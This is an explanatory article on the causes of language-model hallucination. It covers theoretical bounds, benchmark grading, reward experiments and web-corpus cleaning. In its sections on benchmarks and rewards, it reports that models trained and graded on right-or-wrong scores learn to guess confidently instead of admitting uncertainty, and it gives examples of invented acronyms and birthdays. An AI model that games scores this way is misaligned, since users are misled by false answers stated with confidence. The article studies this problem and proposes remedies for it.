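Suppose the only question is one person's birthday, which the training text omits. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about the date, the model gives each one a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. That is correct for the wrong dates but incorrect for the right one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

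The proof separates the model's errors into those above and below the threshold. The model produces each error above the threshold with probability greater than 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements to which the model gives too low a probability. Suppose they make up 30% of the training text. If δ is small, about 30% of the model's output also falls below the threshold. Valid statements can account for very little of that output, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

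### Why training makes δ small

The bound means little if δ is large, so the argument depends on training keeping it small. Kalai and colleagues imagine multiplying the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, and then rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Write A for the set of statements above the threshold. The loss changes with s as follows:

L(s) = constant − p(A)·log s + log(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

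The slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. So if δ is not zero, training can lower the loss by slightly raising or lowering s.

Suppose the statements above the threshold make up 80% of the model's output but only 70% of the text. Then δ is 0.1, and scaling down the probabilities of those statements until they total 70% lowers the average loss by about 0.03 per statement. A model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment should end up with a small δ.

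A model with a small δ cannot avoid errors by being much more cautious than the text it learned from, but it can still be right about things it could have learned. A small δ also does not make a model good, since a useless model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of 0.

### How large the bound is for birthdays

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, which chance picked independently of all the others. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". A singleton is now a question that the text answers exactly once, and sr is the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99%:

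err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to the question that has the fewest, and N is the number of training examples. The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct answer and "I don't know".

The central step of the proof is that training cannot depend on an answer absent from the training data, so we can treat the missing birthdays as if they were picked at random after training. However the model handles the 365 candidates, it will get half of the Is-It-Valid test wrong on average.

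Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The theorem's correction terms lower that minimum, sometimes by a lot.

| Training examples | Subtracted for the number of wrong dates | Subtracted for the sample size | Bound, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|---|
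| 100,000 | 0.5% | 32.9% | None |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% | 19.3% |

If we apply the theorem to birthdays alone, N counts only statements of birthdays, and a corpus of trillions of tokens may not contain 100 million of them. The bound is a minimum, so a model can make many errors even when the bound is low. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest. With 100 million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the bound of 18% is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

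The summary also doesn't distinguish the singleton rate from the share of facts that appear once. The singleton rate divides by the number of examples, not by the number of different facts. If a text gives the birthdays of 100 people, 20 of them once and the other 80 ten times each, then 20% of the facts appear once, but the singleton rate is 20/820, or 2.4%. The lower figure is the right one for the theorem, which assumes that people ask about someone's birthday as often as the training text gives it. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would get more false answers than this figure suggests.

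### What the authors concede

Kalai and colleagues list bad training text ("garbage in, garbage out") as a separate cause of falsehoods and cite evidence that models repeat errors from their training data. They give no theorem for this because they consider it obvious. They expect error rates to be even higher than their bound when the text is noisy. This is clearly right in the simplest case, since a model that matched its training text perfectly would repeat falsehoods as often as they occur in that text.

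*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what they covered and said "I don't know" to everything else. In the example with one missing birthday, a model that always answers "I don't know" where the source text would give the date has an error rate of 0. But its δ is 1, so the lower bound on its error rate is negative and the theorem still holds. The result therefore applies to base models, whose training keeps them close to the source text, and not necessarily to assistants.

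The forum post *Paper close reading* describes a quick test of this. Its author put the question about Adam Kalai's birthday to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and both declined to give a date. DeepSeek's chat model invented one three times in a row, but it too declined once the prompt offered the option of not knowing. These are only a few trials, but they show that an assistant can avoid this error without learning the missing fact. (Why assistants still guess so often, and what the grading of tests has to do with it, is the subject of the next section.)

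However, a model that declines to answer some questions to avoid errors also withholds correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that answers 25% of questions wrongly. To reduce that to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers, because calibration does not separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to choose which answers to withhold.

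### If new facts follow a pattern

The theorems assume that a model has no way to guess an unseen fact. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but much less so for science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model could hardly ever state a new truth, because every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and almost all of them are false.

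So they add a "frontier" of statements that the training text makes plausible without settling. If γ is the chance that a statement the model makes from this frontier is true, then:

new truths / new falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

If γ is one half, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination. If all the model's new statements also came from the frontier, a singleton rate of 20% would lead to about 10% falsehoods rather than 20%.

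Researchers tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then counting exact matches with results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons led to more discoveries. In such fields, the missing facts that cause hallucination are also the ones a model could discover.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that each fact can be worded only one way, as when a prompt asks for a date in a fixed format. They expect hallucination to increase if there are several ways. But then it is unclear what counts as a singleton. If two pages give the same birthday in different words, the fact appears twice, but each sentence appears only once. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by defining calibration over facts, regardless of wording. They note that very simple models can have well-calibrated token probabilities and still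 write mostly gibberish.

This leaves a gap in the case for small δ. The loss applies to strings of tokens, so the argument about rescaling does not automatically carry over to facts. Both papers reprint a chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. But the chart comes from a multiple-choice test, which Kalai and Vempala acknowledge does not measure the kind of calibration they study.

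### Giving up calibration

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, a developer might try to train one that is not calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that this is not enough. They keep Kalai and Vempala's other assumptions and look only at how often a model says something that is not in its training text, which they call its innovation rate. On average:

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

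K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of unseen statements. If a model makes new statements 10% of the time and at most one unseen statement in 365 is true, it hallucinates at least 9.97% of the time on average. This holds however the model distributes its guesses, because most of them are false if it spreads them widely, and if it always makes the same guess, that guess is almost certainly false.

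A model can avoid hallucinating only by never saying anything new or by learning from feedback about what is true, and this setting includes no such feedback. The result also depends on all unseen statements being equally likely to be true, so it is weaker where facts follow a pattern.

More data would help only by leaving fewer facts unseen. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough good data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be made as low as one likes. They were responding to a separate line of work that uses the theory of computation to show that every model fails on infinitely many inputs. Those inputs can still be extremely rare. For example, they might all be longer than anything a person would type. The theorem is compatible with Kalai and Vempala's, because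 a high singleton rate is a sign that there is not yet enough data.

### When the model has seen every fact

Even complete data may not be enough if the model is too small to store it. *Paper close reading* doubts that purely random facts are the main reason for hallucination, and asks how the theory accounts for limited capacity. The post covers only the abstract and introduction of Kalai and colleagues' paper, and a later section of the paper does discuss models that fit the data poorly. Its example is a model that predicts the next word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. But the paper's theorem about arbitrary facts counts only errors from missing facts.

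Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, take the opposite case. Their model has seen every true fact, the data contains no errors, and anything it has not seen counts as false. It only has to recognise the facts it was shown. They prove that if the facts are random and rare among plausible statements, a model that accepts all the true ones and a share ε of the false ones needs about this much memory:

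bits per fact = log₂(1/ε)

A model needs 6.6 bits for each true fact to accept only 1% of false statements, and 10 bits to accept only 0.1%. No finite number of bits per fact reduces the share of false statements accepted to zero when false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

Guo and Li study models that estimate the probability that a statement is true, with a logarithmic penalty for errors. They prove that a model with too little memory does best by being confident about all the true statements and equally confident about some false ones, so no confidence threshold can separate the two. Forgetting some facts or being vaguely unsure about everything is not optimal. Guo and Li found this tendency in small models trained on random strings, and in larger ones trained further on ISBNs, the numbers that identify books.

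This could explain the invented references that Kalai and Vempala's theorem doesn't cover. It also means that noisy text could contribute to hallucination indirectly. If junk crowds out useful facts, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model has fewer bits for each fact and will classify more falsehoods as true, even if the junk contains no falsehoods.

Useful text also takes up a model's memory. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the information a model stores about general rules leaves less room for arbitrary facts. In the paper's experiments, extra training examples that followed from rules did not necessarily help a model tell true arbitrary facts from false ones. The trade-off was smaller in larger models.

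Neither missing facts nor limited memory explains the wrong choices that Hu and colleagues attribute to common associations in the training text.

### Generating language in the limit

A separate line of theory starts from a more hopeful result about a game between an adversary and a generator, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan described in 2024. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) recounts the game. A "language" here is a set of valid strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or all true statements. The adversary secretly picks one language from a list, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce a string it has not yet seen. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the secret language.

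Suppose each language on the list consists of the multiples of some whole number. The adversary reveals 12 and then 18. The secret language could be the multiples of 1, 2, 3 or 6, but 24 belongs to all of them, so it is a safe answer. The generator can avoid mistakes without knowing which language is the secret one.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some generator eventually stops making mistakes. This doesn't contradict the Kalai papers, because the generator has a much easier task. It doesn't have to match how often each string occurs, it has no deadline for its last mistake, and it can use only a tiny part of the language. As Mehrotra and colleagues point out, a program that writes "I generated 1", "I generated 2" and so on would count as a successful generator of English.

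Requiring breadth as well brings errors back, a trade-off that Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas formalised in 2025. In Kalai and colleagues' summary, for many lists of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Like the theorems about singletons, this holds even when the data contains no errors. The trade-off is less severe if partial breadth is enough. Kleinberg and Wei showed that a generator can eventually stop making mistakes and still cover at least an eighth of the language, in a certain limiting sense.

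### How much noise generation can tolerate

Mehrotra and colleagues then let the adversary include invalid strings and leave out valid ones. Their main theorem is that generation remains possible for every such list of languages if the invalid share of the examples shrinks towards zero. This allows infinitely many invalid strings. For example, if every example whose position is a square number (1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on) is invalid, invalid strings make up only 0.1% of the first million examples. The adversary can also omit as many valid strings as it likes, provided that it never runs out of examples.

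If the share of invalid examples stays constant, whether the generator can succeed depends on the list of languages. With at most 1% noise, it can succeed on any list of up to 100 languages, but it fails on some longer lists. Suppose there are 101 languages, and each string belongs to all but one of them. The adversary can rotate through the strings so that each language excludes 1 in 101 examples, just under 1%. Any of the languages could then be the secret one, and whatever string the generator writes is invalid in one of them. As with the consistent errors in Krestnikov's experiments, there is no way to tell from the data which examples are noise.

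Noise reduces how much of the language a generator can cover before it makes avoiding invalid strings impossible. If the list has only finitely many invalid or missing strings, a generator can still cover an eighth of the language over time. But if the list has infinitely many invalid strings, there are cases where no generator can cover any fixed share of the language, even if the noise becomes ever rarer.

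These are worst cases, in which an adversary orders the examples to cause as much trouble as possible. Mehrotra and colleagues also consider an adversary that cannot present hard examples much too early. Breadth is then possible again for every list, as long as the share of invalid examples shrinks towards zero. They suggest that showing a model easier text first, as many developers do, may help it cope with noisy web data. This is a conjecture about real training, and the share of noise in a web corpus may not shrink towards zero as the corpus grows.

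### Adverts in an error-free corpus

The theorems about singletons and memory concern plausible falsehoods, such as an invented birthday. A line promoting a newsletter makes no claim, so the theorems do not explain why a model would add one to a recipe for lentil soup.

The line is also hard to fit into the Is-It-Valid setting, where the training text contains only valid statements. If we count newsletter lines in the corpus as valid, a model that copies one has made no error. If we count them as errors, the corpus is not error-free and the theorem no longer applies. Kalai and colleagues extend their proof to nonsense that a model makes up, but they still assume that the training text contains none, so the extension does not cover clutter that a model copies.

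The theory of generation in the limit can treat adverts as invalid strings, and a suitable generator would eventually stop producing them if they became rare enough. But that generator's goal is to avoid invalid strings, whereas pretraining rewards a model for producing adverts as often as they occur in the corpus. Removing newsletter lines from the corpus would leave a model with none to copy, but the model still couldn't learn the birthday of someone the corpus never mentions.

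## Why do hallucinations survive later training?

An assistant can avoid inventing a birthday by declining to give one, so post-training could in principle remove this kind of hallucination without teaching the model new facts. In practice it has only partly done so. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what the letters PGGB stand for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three gave a wrong answer instead of saying they didn't know.

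This paper is the *Nature* version of the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Both versions argue that pretraining creates the tendency to guess, and that developers then preserve it by grading models in a way that rewards guessing.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0. Because there are only finitely many plausible answers and one of them must be correct, p is always above 0, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Even a guess at an unknown birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average.

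Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and on the other 40 their best guess is right one time in ten. If one answers "I don't know" to those 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores 64. A leaderboard would rank the second model higher, even though it made 36 false statements. Web search does not change this incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing still gains by guessing.

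This can affect real models during post-training, when developers may reward right answers directly. Developers also use test scores to choose between training methods, architectures and datasets, so a method that reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy may never reach the public. Kalai and colleagues contrast hallucination with the habit of starting too many replies with "Certainly". A single extra test could fix that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects any other score. An extra test for hallucination may not be enough, because abstaining still loses points on other tests.

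### How ten benchmarks treat an honest answer

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, or standard tests, to see how common this kind of grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench, in which models try to repair software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". Some are multiple-choice exams without that option, and SWE-bench gives an incorrect fix the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find one. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its guidelines give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Language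 model graders also sometimes accept long answers that are wrong.

The survey is good evidence about public tests in mid-2025, but it doesn't cover the private tests and rewards that companies use in training. Several of the ten tests also have little to do with recalling facts. One checks whether a model follows instructions such as avoiding commas, so linking it to invented birthdays requires a further assumption.

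Developers can also resist the incentive. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it declines to answer most questions on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, and therefore scores lower on accuracy than the older o4-mini.

### A stated penalty for mistakes

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" scores 0. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect:

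score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at this threshold as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile from 67% confidence. The *Nature* version corrects this to 3. With that penalty, the guessing model in the example above would score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, while the honest one would still score 60.

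Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams do it, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add proposals to state the penalty in the question itself and to change how the main benchmarks are graded instead of adding more hallucination tests.

Stating the penalty matters because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. A wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry does more harm than a wrong guess about an acronym. If the penalty is hidden, a model has to use the same level of caution for every question, and the ranking of models depends on which level the examiner had in mind. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

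The *Nature* version tests this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had each model answer every question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Under ordinary grading, this check cut wrong answers but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check raised every model's score at every penalty they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9).

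The gain at a penalty of 0 came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. Using the check to decide when to abstain should not help at that penalty, because abstaining earns nothing.

The models also followed the rule poorly. Telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer isn't enough if it misjudges its chance of being right. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

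### Do newer models know more or abstain more?

A model can make fewer false statements by having learned more answers or by guessing less often, and the SimpleQA results let us separate the two. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy when the question included an instruction to make a best guess, which is a rough measure of how many answers the model has learned.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when told to guess |
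|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | 20% |

For the first four models, the "wrong" and "no answer" columns are calculated from two published scores: accuracy, and a score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. The penalized score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, to within about a point.

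Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same rate of false answers. Gemini almost never abstained, but it answered more questions correctly. Claude's rate was as low only because it declined to answer a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about 45% of the time, close to the 47% for GPT-5.

The two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, are the clearest case of abstention. When told to guess, they answered about the same share of questions correctly, with GPT-5-mini slightly ahead. Without that instruction, o4-mini was wrong more than three times as often as GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini also chose fairly well which questions to decline. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 6 percentage points. It was therefore right on roughly 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had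 answered voluntarily.

The instruction to guess raised GPT-5-mini's errors from 20.8% to 76.7% of questions without changing the model or its training data. The model had many gaps in its knowledge, whatever web text contributed to them, and the increase in errors came from how it handled those gaps.

SimpleQA consists of obscure questions chosen to be hard, so none of these figures is a rate for everyday use. They also describe models that companies have since replaced. The evidence for late-2026 models is less comparable. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers performance on cases that users had flagged. Such cases are useful for checking whether known failures have been fixed, but people flag conversations that went wrong, so a rate measured on them can't be compared with a SimpleQA score or treated as the share of all answers that are false.

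Higher benchmark scores do not guarantee fewer hallucinations. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, covers the November release of GPT-6.2. The flagship version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a composite index of benchmarks, yet developers who tried the new models reported more hallucination. A model tuned to tests that reward guessing might behave like this, but developers' first impressions are weak evidence, and there could be other reasons.

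Kalai and colleagues argue in a summary for OpenAI that more knowledge will never fully eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. A model can avoid hallucinating on those questions only by declining to answer.

### True facts that teach a model to invent

Like grading, the example answers used in post-training can encourage guessing, even when they are all true.

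Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a model further on questions and answers, and varied how many of the answers were facts new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than examples that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it began to give more wrong answers about things it had learned before. Kalai and colleagues summarize that this kind of training can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it, so stopping early avoids much of the harm.

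A plausible explanation is that each example containing a new fact pairs a question the model cannot answer with a confident, specific reply. After enough of these, the model may learn to reply confidently whether or not it has the information. The falsehoods would then come from a mismatch between the examples and the model's knowledge, and an accuracy filter would not remove any of the examples because they are all correct.

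*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when models face questions far from what they know, their answers tend to take the form of the answers given to unfamiliar questions in finetuning. If those training answers are "I don't know", the model learns to answer that way too.

### When the name is familiar and the fact is missing

A model can abstain at the right moments only if it has some internal signal of whether it knows the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) describe such a signal in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

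In their account, the model declines by default because a group of "can't answer" features is active when a user asks the assistant a question. If the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress that group, and the model answers. It answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but replies that it does not know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers switched on the features for familiar names, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

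This suggests that a hallucination can arise without any interference, when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact that someone asks about. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper by other people. His name was apparently familiar enough to turn off the default refusal, but the model lacked the information to answer correctly.

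DeepSeek's invented birthdays for Adam Kalai would fit the same pattern, since a researcher's name appears on many papers but their birthday appears on very few pages. This is only an inference, because the study examined one Anthropic model and a small number of prompts. If the pattern holds more widely, web text does contribute to these errors, but through accurate pages that mention a person often and leave out most facts about them.

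### Errors that a confidence threshold would miss

Models sometimes give false answers even when they know the relevant facts and have no obvious reason to abstain. As described earlier, Hu and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong one of two scientists even though they knew the relevant facts when asked about them separately. The researchers also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which a familiar association points to an option that cannot work. For example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, overlooking that the car has to be there.

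On the 500 questions, Gemini chose wrongly 3.6% of the time, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions don't require obscure knowledge. Hu and colleagues again blame a common association in the training text, this time between short distances and walking. They expect the problem to be smaller if the training text often discussed the two considerations together, because the model could then have learned which one matters in that context.

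A penalty for wrong answers would help with such questions only if the model became less confident when it was about to make the mistake. If the misleading association also makes the model confident, it will answer despite the penalty. The questions offered two options and no way to abstain, so the results cannot show whether the models were uncertain. The results do show that grading does not explain every error, though a better reward might still teach a model to check its reasoning.

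### Changing the reward and keeping the pretraining data

The most direct test of the grading account is to train copies of one base model under different rewards and count each copy's false statements. The copies share the same pretraining data, so that data cannot be the reason for any difference between them. In the *Nature* experiments, Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions given to finished models instead of training any, so they did not run this test.

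*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) compares two rewards for training models that state a numerical confidence with each answer. The first depends only on whether the answer is right. The second also subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so a wrong answer loses 0.81 points if given with 90% confidence and 0.01 points if given with 10%. Training with the first reward made the models' confidence less accurate, while the second made it more accurate without reducing the number of right answers.

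A model can learn to state its confidence more accurately without producing fewer falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated.

*TruthRL* (2025) changes the reward so that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% by the formula above. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong rewards, this reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four tests of factual knowledge. The improvement appeared in both Qwen and Llama models, with and without retrieved documents.

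These experiments fairly strongly support the claim that right-or-wrong rewards make hallucinations persist, because the reward changed while the pretraining text stayed the same. However, most of the hallucinations remained, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Training with explicit thresholds is also hard to apply to ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. Even a model that abstains correctly when a test states a penalty of 3 for wrong answers has no stated penalty to guide how cautious it should be when someone just asks for a birthday.

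## How is web text cleaned, and does cleaning remove the artefacts?

Developers can also clean the text before pretraining. They use rules to filter lines and pages, keep only the languages they want, remove duplicates, and use a classifier to select the best pages. Some recent pipelines add a model that edits or rewrites each page. These steps remove a lot of junk, but most of them keep or discard whole pages, so the clutter on a good page usually ends up in the corpus.

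Suppose a text extractor has turned the lentil soup page into the ten lines below. The title and four steps belong to the recipe, and the other five lines are clutter. The table shows what the line rules of three pipelines would do to each line.

| Line of the page | C4 | FineWeb | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home > Recipes > Soups | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Red lentil soup | Removed | Kept | Kept |
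| Rinse 200 g of red lentils until the water runs clear. | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Fry an onion and two carrots in olive oil for ten minutes. | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Subscribe now for free | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| Join 40,000 home cooks and get a new recipe every Friday. | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Add the lentils and a litre of stock, then simmer for 25 minutes. | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Season with lemon juice and serve with bread. | Kept | Kept | Kept |
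| Read more: Ten winter soups | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| This site uses cookies, as our cookie policy explains. | Removed | Removed | Removed |

### Rules for lines and pages

C4's developers kept a line only if it ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and dropped lines that mentioned JavaScript or a cookie policy. They also dropped whole pages that were too short or contained a curly bracket (a sign of program code) or the dummy text "lorem ipsum". On the soup page, the punctuation rule removes most of the clutter, but it also removes the title and keeps the newsletter line, which is a complete sentence.

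Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tested these rules while building FineWeb. The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage, but it removed about 30% of all tokens. The other rules together helped slightly more than the punctuation rule and removed only about 7%. The team therefore left out the punctuation rule, so four of the five clutter lines survive in the FineWeb column.

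Instead, they added three rules that reject a whole page:

- At most 12% of its lines end in punctuation (this removed 10.1% of tokens).
- At least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.5%).
- At least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7%).

Together, the three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. A page made up mostly of menus would fail them. The soup page passes easily because 60% of its lines end in punctuation, none are duplicates and only 40% are short.

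Many pipelines also use rules that DeepMind wrote for the training data of its Gopher model. These check a page's length, whether it contains common words, and how much of its text is repeated. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, a limit of 30% on duplicated lines removed 6.7% of the data. Repetition limits like this one are the most likely to catch pages such as the Chinese news page with 67 copies of one gambling phrase.

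Other developers have gone back to judging single lines. The rules in *FLUX* (2026) remove navigation trails, cookie notices, form labels such as "Password", lines that begin with "Follow us" or "Subscribe now", and short lines that contain phrases such as "Read more" or "items in cart". They do best on the soup page, keeping the title and removing four of the five clutter lines. They miss the newsletter line because it contains none of the listed phrases. A developer could add "Join" to the list, but the filter would then also delete an instruction to join two pieces of pastry. Such lists also have to be rewritten for each language, as *From Data to Device* (2026) did with C4's line rules for a German model.

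FineWeb's language filter keeps a page if a small classifier gives it a score of at least 0.65 for being English. This removes whole pages of foreign-language spam from an English corpus, but one foreign-language gambling slogan on a long English page would hardly change the score. A language filter also doesn't remove Chinese spam from a Chinese corpus.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, in the making of the Dolma 3 corpus, rules and a language filter reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion, a cut of 84.6%.

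### How deduplication finds copies

Exact copies of a page are easy to find. To find near-copies, most developers use MinHash, which compares pages by the short sequences of words they contain.

Two adverts made from one template, "Book parking near Roma today" and "Book parking near Pisa today", each contain four pairs of neighbouring words. They share two pairs, "book parking" and "parking near", out of six different pairs in all, so their similarity is 2/6, or one third. Real systems typically use sequences of five words instead of pairs.

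Comparing every page with every other page like this would take far too long, so the software computes a short signature for each page. A hash function gives every word pair an arbitrary but fixed number:

| Word pair | Number | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| book parking | 52 | both adverts |
| parking near | 17 | both adverts |
| near Roma | 80 | Roma advert |
| Roma today | 34 | Roma advert |
| near Pisa | 23 | Pisa advert |
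| Pisa today | 61 | Pisa advert |

A page's signature is the smallest number on it. Both adverts have the signature 17, so they match. Two pages' signatures match when the smallest number across both pages belongs to a pair they share, and for these adverts the chance of that is 2 in 6. The chance of a match therefore equals the pages' similarity, and the fraction of matches over many hash functions is a good estimate of it.

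Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight. They treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agreed in at least one group. For pages with similarity s, the probability of a match is:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to 56% for a similarity of 0.7, 92% for 0.8 and 98.8% for 0.85. For the two parking adverts it is only about 0.2%. Longer adverts from the same template would match, because changing the name would affect a smaller share of their word sequences.

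MinHash can remove template adverts and copied pages, but it can't remove a footer shared by otherwise different pages. Two 500-word recipes with the same 50-word footer have a similarity of about 5%, so MinHash will almost never match them, and it shouldn't, because the recipes are different.

Developers remove footers by searching pages for repeated passages. *Olmo 3* first removed exact copies of documents, which reduced 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion, and then near-copies, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, it searched for passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 words of English) that occurred more than once and removed the repeats, keeping at least one copy of each. This removed 14% of the remaining text. The newsletter line is 57 bytes long, so it would survive unless it was part of a repeated passage of that length or sat between two of them.

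Removing duplicate lines would catch repeated clutter. Penedo and colleagues kept only one copy of each line in FineWeb, which removed 77.8% of the tokens and lowered the test scores of models trained on the rest. But their data combined 96 crawls, many of which had saved the same articles, so the method also deleted much ordinary prose. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about the effect of removing repeated clutter alone.

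### Copied text before and after deduplication

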